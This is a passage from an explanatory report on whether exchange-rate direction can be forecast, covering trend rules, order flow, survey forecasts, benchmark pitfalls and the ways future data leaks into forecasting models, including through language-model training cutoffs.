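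They also simulated an investor who used each model's forecasts to divide money among the currencies. The random walk with drift, whose forecasts used only interest rates and each currency's average past change, produced the highest Sharpe ratio, 0.97. For the eight developed currencies alone, its ratio was 0.47. These returns are calculated from the midpoint between buying and selling prices, so trading costs would reduce them.

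Investors therefore still used the carry trade in the 2020s to earn interest while bearing the risk of a crash. The evidence that interest rates forecast the direction of exchange rates is much weaker.

### Trend rules

A trend rule uses only past prices. The most common kind compares a short moving average of the exchange rate with a longer one, and a trader following it buys when the short average is higher and sells when it is lower. In the simplest version, the short average is today's rate. Suppose the last five daily rates for the US dollar are 1.3600, 1.3610, 1.3590, 1.3620 and 1.3650 Canadian dollars. Their average is 1.3614. Today's rate of 1.3650 is higher, so the trader buys US dollars. If the rate falls to 1.3580 tomorrow, the five-day average falls to 1.3610, and the trader sells.

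The rule assumes that moves tend to continue. It can make money even if most of its trades lose, because it closes losing positions fairly soon and holds winning ones as long as the trend lasts.

Rules that trade currencies on past prices were very profitable in the 1970s and 1980s. In *The Significance of Technical Trading-Rule Profits in the Foreign Exchange Market* (1991, journal version 1993), Levich and Thomas applied moving-average and filter rules to currency futures prices from 1976 to 1990, and to thousands of random price histories generated from the same data. Profits on the actual prices were often far higher than nearly all of those on the random histories. Some of the rules had become less profitable by 1986–1990, although profits were still positive on average.

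A trading rule may have become popular because it happened to do well in the past. In 1997 Christopher Neely, Paul Weller and Robert Dittmar avoided this problem by using a computer to find rules. Their genetic program started from random rules, combined the most profitable ones and repeated the process. They searched for rules in earlier data and measured the profits on data from 1981 to 1995.

Neely, Weller and Ulrich (2009), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, examined how these and other published rules had performed since. Nobody could have chosen the rules to fit the later data, which didn't exist yet. The table shows average annual returns after costs. Neely and colleagues assumed that costs fell from 10 basis points per change of position in 1973 to about 2 in June 2005, when their data end.

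| Type of rule | Original period | Return | Later period | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rules, ten currencies | 1973–1980 | 5.1% | 1981–2005 | 2.9% |
| Levich and Thomas's rules, four currencies | 1976–1990 | just under 7% | 1991–2005 | −0.1% |
| Buying at a new high and selling at a new low | 1982–1990 | 5.7% | 1991–2005 | 1.9% |
| Statistical model of past returns | 1979–1987 | 7.1% | 1987–2005 | 3.0% |
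| Genetic program, six currency pairs | 1981–1995 | 2.9% | 1995–2005 | 0.2% |
| Model that switches between market states | 1982–1998 | 6.2% | 1999–2005 | 2.9% |

Every type of rule did worse in the later period. If luck had produced the early profits, they should have vanished as soon as the original data ended. Neely and colleagues found that sudden drop only for Levich and Thomas's rules. Most of the others declined more gradually, so the researchers concluded that the early profits were real and that traders competed them away. They also found that filter and moving-average rules had stopped making profits by the early 1990s, while less familiar rules probably still made some. Returns varied so much that the decline was not statistically significant for most individual currencies.

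*Technical trading* (Hsu, Taylor and Wang, 2016) is the broadest test. It applied more than 21,000 trading rules to daily data for 30 currencies against the US dollar, with data for developed currencies running from 1971 to September 2015. After costs and a correction for the number of rules tried, it found at least one rule with a significant profit for 15 of the 30 currencies. Five of the 15 were among the nine developed currencies: the mark and its successor the euro, the yen, the Swiss franc, the Swedish krona and the New Zealand dollar. The Canadian dollar was not among them. The best rules for these five earned an average of 6.9% a year.

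When they divided the history into shorter periods, they found significant rules for five developed currencies in 1972–1976, a few in the 1980s and none since the early 1990s. They point out that real profits are harder to detect in short periods, but their out-of-sample test gave a similar result. They chose the best rules using data up to the end of 2011 and followed them until September 2015. The rules earned 1.35% a year in developed currencies, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.24, which was not significantly different from zero. In emerging currencies they earned 7.3% a year, with a Sharpe ratio of 1.81.

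The result for emerging currencies is harder to judge. Kuang, Schröder and Wang tested 25,988 strategies and found some that earned 30% a year. Hundreds or thousands of the strategies were statistically significant by ordinary tests, but almost none were after a correction for the number tried. Hsu and colleagues used a more powerful test and found profits, but they estimated trading costs as a third of the quoted spread. Costs only about three times as high would have wiped out the profit for the Taiwanese dollar, the Israeli shekel and the Russian rouble. Governments have also managed some of these exchange rates, so a past trend may reflect a policy that has since ended.

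The best trend rules imply only modest skill at predicting direction. The highest significant Sharpe ratio for a developed currency over the whole 45 years was 0.75, for the yen. By the formulas given earlier, a trader who bets every day needs a hit rate of about 52% to 53% to reach that ratio.

These tests don't cover the 2020s. Recent results of the currency funds in the BarclayHedge index don't show how trend rules did, because those funds use many methods. Since simple rules had stopped working for the major currencies by the early 1990s, anyone who says they work now should have to show it.

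### Order flow

Every trade has a buyer and a seller, but usually one of them starts it by accepting the other's price. Order flow is the value of trades started by buyers minus the value of trades started by sellers. If customers start trades to buy 300 million US dollars from dealers and to sell 200 million to them, order flow is +100 million dollars.

Order flow can move prices because it carries information that nobody has in full. A Canadian exporter knows its own sales and exchanges what it earns abroad for Canadian dollars. A dealer that sees many exporters doing this learns something about Canadian trade before the official figures appear, and changes its quotes.

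Martin Evans and Richard Lyons measured the effect in 2002, using trades between dealers over four months of 1996. They regressed each day's change in the exchange rate on that day's order flow and the change in the interest gap. The regression explained more than 60% of the variation for the dollar against the mark and more than 40% for the dollar against the yen, whereas the models in the previous section explained almost none. Net purchases of 1 billion dollars raised the price of the dollar by about 0.5%.

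But order flow explains a move as it happens. Someone who knows at the end of Tuesday that buyers dominated that day can say why the dollar rose, but only after it has risen. Tuesday's order flow would help forecast Wednesday's move only if order flow persisted from one day to the next without traders noticing, or if prices absorbed it slowly.

In 2005 Evans and Lyons made genuine forecasts using Citibank's records of its customers' trades. Over a three-year test, their model beat the random walk at horizons from one day to one month and accounted for almost 16% of the variation in monthly changes. If forecasts and returns are jointly normal, an R² of 16% means getting the direction right about 63% of the time. That would be a remarkable result, but the test covered only 36 separate months, and hardly anyone outside the bank could see the data.

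Hsu and colleagues call the evidence that order flow helps predict exchange rates mixed. They cite a 2008 study by Michael Sager and Mark Taylor, who found little forecasting value in the order-flow data that banks sell to clients. In the 2020s, a large dealer may well still gain some forecasting skill from seeing its customers' orders, but a researcher who has only daily exchange rates lacks that information.

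### Seconds and days

Prices are more predictable over a few seconds than over a day. One reason is that related prices do not all change at the same instant. If a euro costs 1.10 US dollars and a US dollar costs 150 yen, a euro should cost 165 yen. If the dollar then jumps to 150.15 yen, the euro should cost 165.17 yen, and a fast computer can predict the rise before dealers update their quotes. Waiting orders also help with prediction, because the next small move is more likely to be up when many buyers and few sellers are queuing at the best prices.

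The strongest evidence comes from shares. Yacine Aït-Sahalia and colleagues reported in 2022 that returns on large American companies' shares are systematically predictable over very short horizons, and that the predictability depends on having data only milliseconds old. For currencies, Alain Chaboud and three co-authors studied trading in the euro, dollar and yen in 2003–2007 and found that mismatches between the three exchange rates became rarer as computers did more of the trading.

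Little of this remains over a day. In the data of Hsu and colleagues, the correlation between one day's return and the next ranged from −0.019 to 0.062 for the nine developed currencies. Even at 0.062, a forecast based on the previous day's return would get the direction right only about 52% of the time.

Short-horizon predictability has probably lasted into the 2020s because most people can't profit from it. Even a 60% hit rate on five-minute trades in the US dollar against the Canadian dollar is far below the break-even rate. The firms that do profit have very fast connections and low costs, and their success isn't evidence that monthly forecasts work.

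### Professional forecasters

Surveys show how well people who should know the currency market predict its direction. *Rationality and Forecasting Accuracy of Exchange Rate Expectations* examines monthly forecasts for 33 currencies against the US dollar from 2004 to 2012. The forecasts come from Consensus Economics, which surveys banks, other businesses and academics, and FX4Casts, which surveys 45 large financial institutions. The table gives the share of average forecasts that got the direction right. The last row is the mean for the ten developed currencies in the study.

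| US dollar against | 3 months, Consensus | 3 months, FX4Casts | 12 months, Consensus | 12 months, FX4Casts | 24 months, Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian dollar | 46.7% | 53.3% | 53.1% | 80.2% | 51.2% |
| Euro | 50.5% | 49.5% | 68.8% | 65.6% | 67.9% |
| Pound | 60.0% | 53.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Yen | 45.7% | 36.2% | 35.4% | 34.4% | 40.5% |
| Ten developed currencies | 49.8% | 48.9% | 59.2% | 60.7% | 59.5% |

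Three months ahead, the forecasters beat chance by a statistically significant margin only for the pound, and only in one of the two surveys. In both surveys, their forecasts had a larger mean squared error than the no-change forecast for all ten developed currencies. The invented network's 58.3% at one month is higher than either survey's three-month score for every developed currency except the pound.

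Hit rates are much higher at horizons of a year or more, but they rest on few independent observations. The 96 monthly forecasts overlap and cover at most nine separate twelve-month periods. The currencies also tend to move together against the dollar, and Denmark ties its krone to the euro, so forecasting the krone is almost the same test as forecasting the euro. The hit rates are also fragile. For the Canadian dollar, one survey was right 77 times and the other 51 times over the same 96 months.

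Forecasters of emerging currencies can have high hit rates without any skill. Consensus Economics' panel was right about the direction of the Pakistani rupee in 97.9% of its twelve-month forecasts, because the rupee kept falling and the panel always predicted a fall.

The study ends in 2012, so it can't show whether the better long-horizon results continued into the 2020s. Those results agree with the evidence from purchasing power parity that direction is easier to forecast over years than over months. Forecasts a few months ahead were also weak in an earlier study of 30 individual forecasters from 1989 to 1991, in which only two had smaller errors than the no-change forecast.

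## Choosing the right target and benchmark

Forecasts of the major currencies, like those of the Pakistani rupee, can score well without any skill if researchers forecast the wrong quantity or use the wrong benchmark.

### Price levels

Many papers forecast the level of an exchange rate and report the ordinary R²:

R² = 1 − (model's mean squared error ÷ variance of the actual rate)

The variance measures how far the rate varies around its average over the test period, so the formula compares the model with a forecast that the rate will equal that average every day. This benchmark is easy to beat, because yesterday's rate is usually much closer to today's than the average over a year or more is. The out-of-sample R² defined earlier compares the model with the no-change forecast instead, and can give a very different result.

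Suppose a rate typically moves by 0.5% a day and has a standard deviation of 3.7% around its average. The no-change forecast misses by about 0.5%, so its ordinary R² is 1 − (0.5 ÷ 3.7)², or 0.982. Its out-of-sample R² is zero by definition. A neural network with an ordinary R² of 0.97 would look excellent, but its mean squared error would be 64% larger than that of the no-change forecast. A model that cut the no-change forecast's squared error by 2% would have real skill, but it would raise the ordinary R² only from 0.9817 to 0.9821.

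A longer test makes the ordinary R² look better. Over n days, the variance of a random walk around its average is typically about n ÷ 6 times the variance of one day's move. The no-change forecast therefore has an R² of roughly 1 − 6 ÷ n, which is 0.976 for a year of 252 trading days and 0.998 for ten years.

Papers often plot the forecasts and the actual rate as two lines on one graph. If each forecast is just yesterday's rate, the forecast line is the actual line moved one day to the right, and on a graph of several years the two lines almost overlap. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, explain that readers judge the small horizontal distance between the lines, while the forecast error is the vertical distance. A graph of forecast returns against actual returns is harder to misread.

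*Enhancing Exchange Rate Forecasting with Explainable Deep Learning Models* (2024), for example, ranks nine deep-learning models by their errors and supports the ranking with a graph of forecasts and actual rates. A reader cannot determine from either the ranking or the graph whether the best model beats the no-change forecast.

A model that beats the no-change forecast on a random walk is lucky, so Hewamalage and colleagues conclude that nobody can judge a complex model of such a series without this benchmark. No other forecast of a random walk has a smaller expected squared error, but they add that people sometimes distrust the no-change forecast because it is a flat line when made once for many days ahead, which looks unrealistic.

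Training on levels can also make a model worse. If USDCAD stayed between 1.20 and 1.40 in the training data and then rises to 1.45, a network trained only on levels may keep forecasting rates inside the old range. Hewamalage and colleagues give an example in which models trained on the level of a rising series had this problem. In another example, they trained the models on changes, and the forecasts resembled the no-change forecast.

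### The Exchange-Rate dataset

Deep-learning researchers have tested many models on Exchange-Rate, a dataset of exchange-rate levels that Guokun Lai and colleagues introduced in 2018. It contains daily rates for eight countries, and *A K-variate Time Series Is Worth K Words* (2022) gives its period as 1990 to 2016. It became a standard test of long-range forecasting, alongside data on electricity use, road traffic and weather. A model uses a stretch of past values to forecast the next 96, 192, 336 or 720 days, and researchers average the squared errors over all those days and all eight currencies.

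By 2022 the leading models were Transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models. *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022) compared five of them with the no-change forecast, which repeats the last known value for every future day. It also tested some very simple new models. One of these, DLinear, splits a series into a smooth trend and a remainder and forecasts each as a weighted sum of its past values. The table shows mean squared errors on rescaled exchange rates for the no-change forecast, DLinear and three of the Transformers.

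| Days ahead | Repeat last value | DLinear | FEDformer | Autoformer | Informer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 0.081 | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.197 | 0.847 |
| 192 | 0.167 | 0.157 | 0.271 | 0.300 | 1.204 |
| 336 | 0.305 | 0.305 | 0.460 | 0.509 | 1.672 |
| 720 | 0.823 | 0.643 | 1.195 | 1.447 | 2.478 |

Repeating the last value beat all five Transformers at every horizon, with an error 31% to 45% lower than that of FEDformer, the best of them. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Transformers had fitted sudden random changes in the training data and so predicted trends that didn't happen. The error from repeating the last value roughly doubled from the 96-day to the 192-day horizon, as it would for a random walk.

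DLinear clearly beat the no-change forecast only at a horizon of 720 days, where its error was 22% lower. The test data cover about 1,500 days, enough for only two separate 720-day periods, so this is weak evidence that DLinear can forecast exchange rates.

Zeng and colleagues tested models from 2022 and earlier, so their results don't show how well current networks forecast. But researchers had been ranking models on this dataset even though a forecast that needs no model would have beaten them all.

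*A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (2022), which introduced an improved Transformer, used eight other datasets and set this dataset apart, citing Zeng's result and Rossi's conclusion about the random walk. Other papers continued to use it. *TSLANet* (2024) calls it "vital for financial forecasting". *Lightweight and Data-Efficient Multivariate Time Series Forecasting using Residual-Stacked Gaussian (RS-GLinear) Architecture* (2025) tests a new model on it at the same four horizons and compares the errors with published figures for earlier Transformers. Beating those Transformers is not evidence of skill, because the no-change forecast beats them too.

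### Monthly averages

A monthly exchange rate can be the rate on the last day of the month or the average of the month's daily rates. The Federal Reserve's monthly figures are averages. Averages are useful to a company that earns foreign currency throughout the month, but their changes are partly predictable even when the daily rate is a random walk.

Suppose a US dollar costs 1.3600 Canadian dollars throughout December and the first half of January. It then jumps by 1% to 1.3736 and stays there through the end of February. The January average is 1.3668, about 0.5% higher than December's. The February average is 1.3736, another 0.5% higher, although the rate didn't move in February.

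Working (1960), in *Note on the Correlation of First Differences of Averages in a Random Chain*, worked out the size of this effect. The change from one monthly average to the next is a weighted sum of the daily moves in both months. A move near the boundary between the months has almost its full effect on the change, while a move near the start of the first month or the end of the second has very little. Every daily move in January therefore affects both the change from December to January and the change from January to February. If there are m trading days in a month and the daily rate is a random walk, the correlation between successive changes is

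correlation = (m² − 1) ÷ (2 × (2m² + 1))

With 21 trading days this is 0.249, and it never goes above 0.25.

Somebody who predicts that last month's direction will repeat is right 58.0% of the time, according to the formula that converts a correlation into a hit rate. A forecaster who also uses the size of last month's change can cut the squared error of the month-average no-change forecast by 6.2%. Making the best use of all earlier monthly changes cuts that error by up to 6.7% and raises the hit rate to 58.3%. Over ten years, that hit rate gives 70 correct months out of 120, the score in the invented claim. If the invented paper used monthly averages, the network could have reached its score by learning the correlation that averaging creates between monthly changes.

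A trader cannot profit from the predictable part, because nobody can buy at last month's average. In the example, someone who buys US dollars at the end of January pays 1.3736, and the dollar is still worth 1.3736 at the end of February.

A model that uses daily rates can do better still. If the rate ends January above its January average, the February average will probably be above the January average too. McCarthy and Snudden (2025), in *Forecasts of Period-average Exchange Rates*, simulated 5,000 random walks and used the last daily rate of each month to forecast the next month's average. These forecasts got the direction of change in the average right 74% of the time, and their root mean squared error was 27% lower than that of a forecast equal to last month's average. The advantage shrank at longer horizons, with a hit rate of 61% three months ahead and 55% a year ahead.

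They then made forecasts for 83 countries from 2004 to 2022, using only the data available at the time. The table shows the share of countries in which one-month-ahead forecasts of the ordinary exchange rate against the US dollar were significantly better than each benchmark. The forecasts came from four simple models that used daily or end-of-month rates.

| Measure | Benchmark: last month's average | Benchmark: last daily rate |
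|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 74–80% | 3–4% |
| Direction | 93–95% | 5–18% |

Both columns use the same forecasts and differ only in the benchmark. At the 5% level, about 5% of tests would be significant by chance, so the apparent success on squared error disappears. Some evidence of success in forecasting direction remains, mostly for two of the four models.

The right benchmark for a monthly average is the last daily rate before the forecast, because if the daily rate is a random walk, that rate is the best forecast of the average in every later month. A claim to forecast direction should then be tested on whether next month's average is above or below that rate. Researchers who don't need averages can avoid the problem by using end-of-month rates. A teaching note from San José State University similarly advises taking values at a fixed point in each interval.

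Few researchers have used this benchmark. McCarthy and Snudden found 18 studies that forecast the average exchange rate between two currencies over a month, quarter or year, and all 18 used the previous period's average as the no-change forecast. McCarthy (2023), in *Essays in Empirical Macroeconomics and Finance*, describes gains over that average as "expected by construction".

The 18 studies include two that the case for predictability relies on. Kilian and Taylor found predictability two to three years ahead, where the two benchmarks are almost equally accurate, so the choice between them matters little. Molodtsova and Papell's Taylor-rule forecasts were for one month ahead, where the choice matters most. Their models may not have captured the effect of averaging, since many models that use only monthly averages don't, but the test still needs to be repeated against the last daily rate.

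Meese and Rogoff used end-of-month rates for the mark, the yen and the pound. For the trade-weighted dollar they had only averages, which made the no-change forecast easier to beat, but their models still forecast less accurately.

McCarthy and Snudden found predictability in trade-weighted exchange rates adjusted for inflation. In up to 56% of countries, the models had significantly smaller squared errors than a forecast based on the last daily value. Central banks may find such forecasts useful, but traders can't buy these indices directly.

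### Always predicting a rise

How often a forecaster who always says "up" is right depends on the average return and the volatility. If returns are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the probability of a rise is

P(up) = Φ(μ ÷ σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. Peter Christoffersen and Francis Diebold used this relationship in 2006 to connect the direction of returns with their volatility.

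A share index that gains 7% a year on average with an annual volatility of 16% has a mean monthly return of 0.58% and a monthly standard deviation of 4.6%. The ratio of the two is 0.126, so if monthly returns are normally distributed, the chance that the index rises in a given month is Φ(0.126), or 55%. The table compares this index with a currency that has a drift of 0.5% a year and an annual volatility of 7.9%.

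| Horizon | Share index: chance of a rise | Currency: chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 51.1% | 50.2% |
| One month | 55.0% | 50.7% |
| One year | 66.9% | 52.5% |
| Five years | 83.6% | 55.6% |

The chance of a rise increases with the horizon because the mean return grows faster than its standard deviation. A hit rate of 67% for a share index one year ahead is therefore not evidence of skill. If the invented claim had been about this share index, always predicting a rise would have been right in 66 months on average, only four fewer than the network.

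For a currency, the same rule is barely better than a coin toss on average, but a particular test period can have many more rises than falls, or the reverse. A paper should therefore report the share of periods in which the price rose. A forecaster at the time would not have known that share and would have had to use the share of rises up to the date of each forecast.

Always predicting "up" for monthly share returns gives an accuracy at the bottom of the 55% to 60% range that Zhang reports for financial forecasting studies. Predicting that a monthly average will move in the same direction as it did the month before is right 58% of the time.

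### Changing volatility

The formula also implies that the chance of a rise can change when the average return does not. Suppose the share index's average return is always 0.58% a month, but its standard deviation is 3% in calm months and 8% in turbulent ones. The chance of a rise is then 57.7% in a calm month and 52.9% in a turbulent one. Volatility is fairly predictable, so a forecaster can predict these probabilities without being able to predict the average return.

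Forecasting whether a month will be calm or volatile doesn't raise the hit rate for share prices, because the chance of a rise is above 50% in both and the best call is always "up". It does help a forecaster judge how confident to be in that call. It is even less useful for currencies, because if the average return is zero and gains and losses are symmetric, the chance of a rise is 50% whatever the volatility.

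Returns can also be skewed, or lopsided. Suppose a currency rises by 1% in three months out of four and falls by 3% in the other. Always forecasting "up" would be right 75% of the time but earn nothing on average. High-interest currencies, which are prone to sudden crashes, may behave a little like this. If the skewness changes predictably over time, the direction is predictable even when the average return is zero.

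Christoffersen, Diebold and colleagues (2006), in *Direction-of-Change Forecasts Based on Conditional Variance, Skewness and Kurtosis Dynamics*, tested how much this helps on 20 share indices. They forecast the probability of a rise over one, two and three months from 1994 to mid-2004, and used the proportion of past periods with a rise as the benchmark. They scored each forecast by the gap between the predicted probability and the outcome, counting a rise as 1 and a fall as 0. Their models had a smaller average gap than the benchmark in just under half of the cases, and the improvement was always very small. The models did worse when scored on squared gaps.

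The models did better in the calmest third of periods, beating the benchmark in 18 of the 20 indices. The largest improvement was for Danish shares at the three-month horizon, where the average gap was 23% smaller than the benchmark's. But the test covered only 42 quarters, so this result rests on about 14 forecasts, and it is the best of many combinations of index, horizon and model.

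## Checking for information from the future

Even against the right benchmark, a model will look skilful if information from the test period reaches it before it makes its forecast. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, this leakage is harder to avoid in forecasting than in other uses of machine learning. Researchers usually retrain a forecasting model as they move through the test period, so old test data properly becomes training data, and the same code handles training and test data. Outsiders often have to trust that the software keeps the two apart, but it doesn't always do so. *Trend-encoded Probabilistic Multi-order Model* (2025), a paper on forecasting shares, reports that the forecasting package pyfts uses future data when it predicts.

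### A centred average of pure noise

Smoothing is the easiest leak to work out exactly. Suppose that daily returns are pure noise, and that a researcher replaces each one with a centred three-day average:

smoothed returnₜ = (rₜ₋₁ + rₜ + rₜ₊₁) ÷ 3

If the returns are −0.2% on Monday, +0.1% on Tuesday and +0.7% on Wednesday, the smoothed return for Tuesday is the average of the three, +0.2%. A model that uses this number on Tuesday evening to forecast Wednesday will correctly predict a rise, because the number includes a third of Wednesday's return.

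If σ is the standard deviation of the returns, the smoothed return has a standard deviation of σ ÷ √3 and a covariance of σ² ÷ 3 with the next day's return, so the correlation between them is 1 ÷ √3, or 0.58. The formula that converts a correlation into a hit rate gives 69.6% for the model, and its out-of-sample R² is 33%. An average of the latest three returns, which anyone could calculate on Tuesday evening, has no correlation with Wednesday's return and gives a hit rate of 50%.

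A model that also receives the raw returns can do much better. Three times the smoothed return, minus Monday's and Tuesday's returns, equals Wednesday's return (0.6 + 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.7).

Wider averages leak less information from the future. The correlation for a centred average of *w* periods is 1 ÷ √w, which gives a hit rate of 64.8% for five periods and 58.3% for fifteen. A centred fifteen-month average of pure noise would therefore be enough to produce the invented claim of 70 correct months out of 120.

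*Machine Learning and the Random Walk Puzzle* (2026), a study of the US dollar against the Canadian dollar, shows how to rule out the use of future information. It gives formulas for its three-, six- and twelve-month averages, and each average ends with the month before the forecast.

### Decomposition and scaling

Many forecasting papers split a series into components, from rapid fluctuations to slow trends, and train a network on them. A common method is empirical mode decomposition, which draws one smooth curve through the local highs and another through the local lows. Subtracting the midpoint of the two curves leaves the fastest component, and the method then repeats this on the rest. Today's price is a local high only if tomorrow's is lower, so tomorrow's price affects today's component. Bohra and Vishwakarma (2026) point out in *DSTNet* that wavelet transforms, which compare the series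 around each date with a short wave, also usually use data from both sides of the date.

The leak occurs when researchers decompose the whole series before dividing it into training and test data. *A Novel Method Combines Moving Fronts, Data Decomposition and Deep Learning* (2023) calls this "one-time decomposition" and cites fifteen published studies that used it.

Jiang, Wu and Chen (2024), in *Revisiting the Efficacy of Signal Decomposition in AI-based Time Series Prediction*, measured the effect of using future data in forecasts. They trained an LSTM (a neural network that reads a series one step at a time) on six series: wave height, wind speed, humidity, solar power, air pressure and temperature. They then added components from three decomposition methods, calculated first from the whole series and then from past data only.

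Decomposing the whole series cut errors by as much as 91.4%, but decomposing only past data gave slightly higher errors than the plain LSTM for every method and every series. Most of the false improvement came from the fastest component, which the next value affects most. The networks received the raw series along with the components, so much of the next value could probably be calculated from their inputs, as in the noise example. The leak also reduced errors for simple networks and Transformers.

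These effects may not be the same size for exchange rates, because the weather has patterns that a network can learn without leakage. But leakage only requires a component that depends on later values. Bohra and Vishwakarma used filters that look only backwards to forecast seven share indices and gold. One day ahead, their errors were 0.7% to 0.9% lower than those of the no-change forecast, but the difference was not statistically significant. The forecasts did not help to time purchases of any of the seven indices. If a paper that uses decomposition reports errors on daily prices that are half those of the no-change forecast, leakage is the most likely reason.

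The remedy is to repeat the decomposition for every forecast date. *VMDNet* (2025), a model of electricity demand, decomposes each input window separately. *Tourist arrival forecasting with game-theoretic social influence weighting and deep learning* (2025) also applies the rule to scaling, filling gaps between observations and choosing the model.

Scaling the data causes a smaller leak. Neural networks train better on numbers of similar size, so researchers often subtract the average from a series and divide by its standard deviation, or rescale it to run from 0 to 1. *Development of a hybrid method for stock trading* (2022) counts this as using future data if the average or range is calculated from the whole series, and notes that many papers do it.

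Suppose a monthly exchange rate follows a random walk for ten years, and a researcher subtracts its ten-year average. A negative value then means the rate is below an average that includes later months. Predicting a rise whenever the value is negative, and a fall otherwise, will be right about 54% of the time, because later rises pull the average up. Calculating the average and range from the training data alone prevents this.

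### Shuffling and overlapping windows

Random shuffling is standard in machine learning, for example when researchers divide photographs into training and test sets. With a time series, it puts days from the future into the training data.

Suppose a model forecasts the return over the next 20 trading days, and the researcher assigns days to the training and test sets at random. Most test days then have a neighbouring day in the training set. The two 20-day returns share 19 daily returns, so their correlation is 0.95. The inputs for the two days are also nearly identical, so a flexible network can match the test day to its neighbour and repeat the neighbour's outcome. On a random walk, this would give the right direction about 90% of the time.

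Splitting the data by date removes most of this leak, but some remains where the training and test periods meet. If the test period begins in January 2020 and the model forecasts twelve-month returns, a training example from June 2019 includes the returns of the first half of 2020. The researcher has to leave out the training examples whose outcomes run into the test period.

*Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting* (Albelali and Ahmed, 2025) measured the effect of windows that straddle a boundary by forecasting daily temperatures with an LSTM, with the windows built either before or after dividing the data. With a single split by date, building the windows first usually lowered the apparent error by less than 5%. In ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data into ten blocks and tests on each after training on the other nine, the apparent error fell by up to 20.5%. This method creates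 more boundaries, and most test blocks have training data on both sides. The percentages come from a single temperature series, so they are only a rough guide for other data.

Hewamalage and colleagues warn that one series may contain information about another's future. A set of series can therefore leak information from the future even if each one looks clean on its own. For example, a researcher might train a network on many currencies up to 2024 and test it on the Canadian dollar in 2020. The training data would then include the US dollar's moves against the euro and the pound in 2020, and currencies often move together against the US dollar.

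### Publication dates and closing times

Economic figures appear after the period they describe. The American unemployment rate for March comes out in April, but spreadsheets usually list it in the row for March. A model that forecasts April's exchange rate from that row uses a number that nobody had at the end of March.

Statistical agencies also revise many figures, sometimes years later, and an ordinary database holds only the latest version. A fair test needs the figures as they stood on each forecast date. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis keeps an archive of past versions, called ALFRED.

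Future information can leak in a similar way when prices come from different hours of the same day. The Federal Reserve's daily exchange rates are noon rates in New York, while many other sources record a rate in the late afternoon. If a model forecasts the change from noon today to noon tomorrow, and one of its inputs is today's rate at 4 p.m., that input already includes the first four hours of the 24-hour change. If the exchange rate is a random walk that moves evenly through the day, the correlation between the four-hour change and the 24-hour change is 0.41, which gives a hit rate of 63%. For a forecast of the change over a month, the same four hours would give a hit rate of only about 53%, so mismatched hours alone would not explain the invented claim.

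*Hybrid Neural-Classical Correction for Frozen Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on share prices, describes a careful design in which each trading day's inputs all come from before 9:30 a.m. and the model forecasts returns between 9:30 and 10:30.

News and social media posts can also contain information from the future. *A Review of Large Language Models for Stock Price Forecasting* (2026) warns that posts about a company's results often mention how the share price reacted. If the dataset dates such a post too early, the model is given the price change it is supposed to predict. Discussion of one event can also continue for days or months, so the review recommends keeping all posts about it on the same side of the split between training and test data.

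### Memory in language models

A large language model learns from text written up to a certain date, its training cutoff. If a researcher asks it to forecast the market as of January 2020, its answer may draw on later events covered in that text. For example, Li, Wang and Ma (2026) note in *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* that a model trained in 2024 already encodes how shares moved in 2018–2020. Researchers often hide company names to prevent this, but *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) points out that hiding them removes only some of the clues.

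*DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect on share returns using families of models with a different training cutoff for each year. In the clean test, a model trained on data up to the end of one year scored the next year's headlines. In the other test, the newest model scored every year's headlines. The table shows the results of trading on those scores.

| Model | Return, clean | Return, newest model | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, newest model |
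|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIT-4B | 29.6 basis points | 32.7 basis points | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| DatedGPT-instruct | 28.3 basis points | 33.0 basis points | 3.20 | 3.65 |
| PIT-4B-FT | 5.9 basis points | 9.7 basis points | 0.86 | 1.46 |

The newest model earned 10% to 17% more for the first two families and 64% more for the third. Most of the return remained in the clean test, so memory was not its main source. Some of the difference may be legitimate, since a newer model may be better at reading headlines.

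Language models' forecast error also rises once the test period falls after their training cutoff. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 120 weekly series of Google search interest, before and after June 2024. Error rose by about 15% for Gemini-2.0-Flash and about 12% for DeepSeek-V3, two language models with that cutoff. It rose by less than 2% for two time-series foundation models (networks trained in advance on many numerical series). Their training data contained none of the test series, so the later period was probably not much harder to forecast.

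Comparing scores before and after the cutoff is not enough to measure leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) tested five leading models on questions about events that were all resolved after the models' cutoffs, so memory could not have helped. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, the pattern auditors treat as a sign of leakage. A model legitimately knows more about the months just before its cutoff, and this knowledge helps less with later questions because it goes out of date. Zhang and Stadie proved that scores alone cannot separate this effect from leakage. A researcher needs something else to compare with, such as a similar model with an earlier cutoff.

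They also showed why a faint memory matters. Suppose that a model moves its forecast a fraction *w* of the way from its honest estimate to the true outcome. Its error shrinks to 1 − w times the original, so its squared error falls by

1 − (1 − w)² = w × (2 − w)

Moving halfway removes 75% of the squared error, and moving 30% of the way removes 51%.

To check their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of some questions. That copy's advantage grew with the number of documents per question, and was about 13 times larger on the hardest fifth of questions than on the easiest fifth. They then looked for a sudden drop in the performance of released models at each model's cutoff. On the forecasting questions, they found a clear drop only for GPT-5.5, though their tests could have missed smaller effects in the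 other models. On programming problems with known release dates, they also found significant drops for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The forecasting questions were about events and had yes-or-no answers. If the same holds for exchange rates, memory should help most with surprising and widely reported moves, such as the dollar's fall against the yen in August 2024.

### Checks a reader can apply

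A reader who has the data and code can cut the dataset off at one forecast date, rerun all the preparation steps, and compare the inputs for that date with those the researchers used. Any input that changes depended on later data. Without the code, the order of the steps in the paper is a good clue. Scaling, smoothing or decomposition should come after the split, and the paper should give the dates that went into each average.

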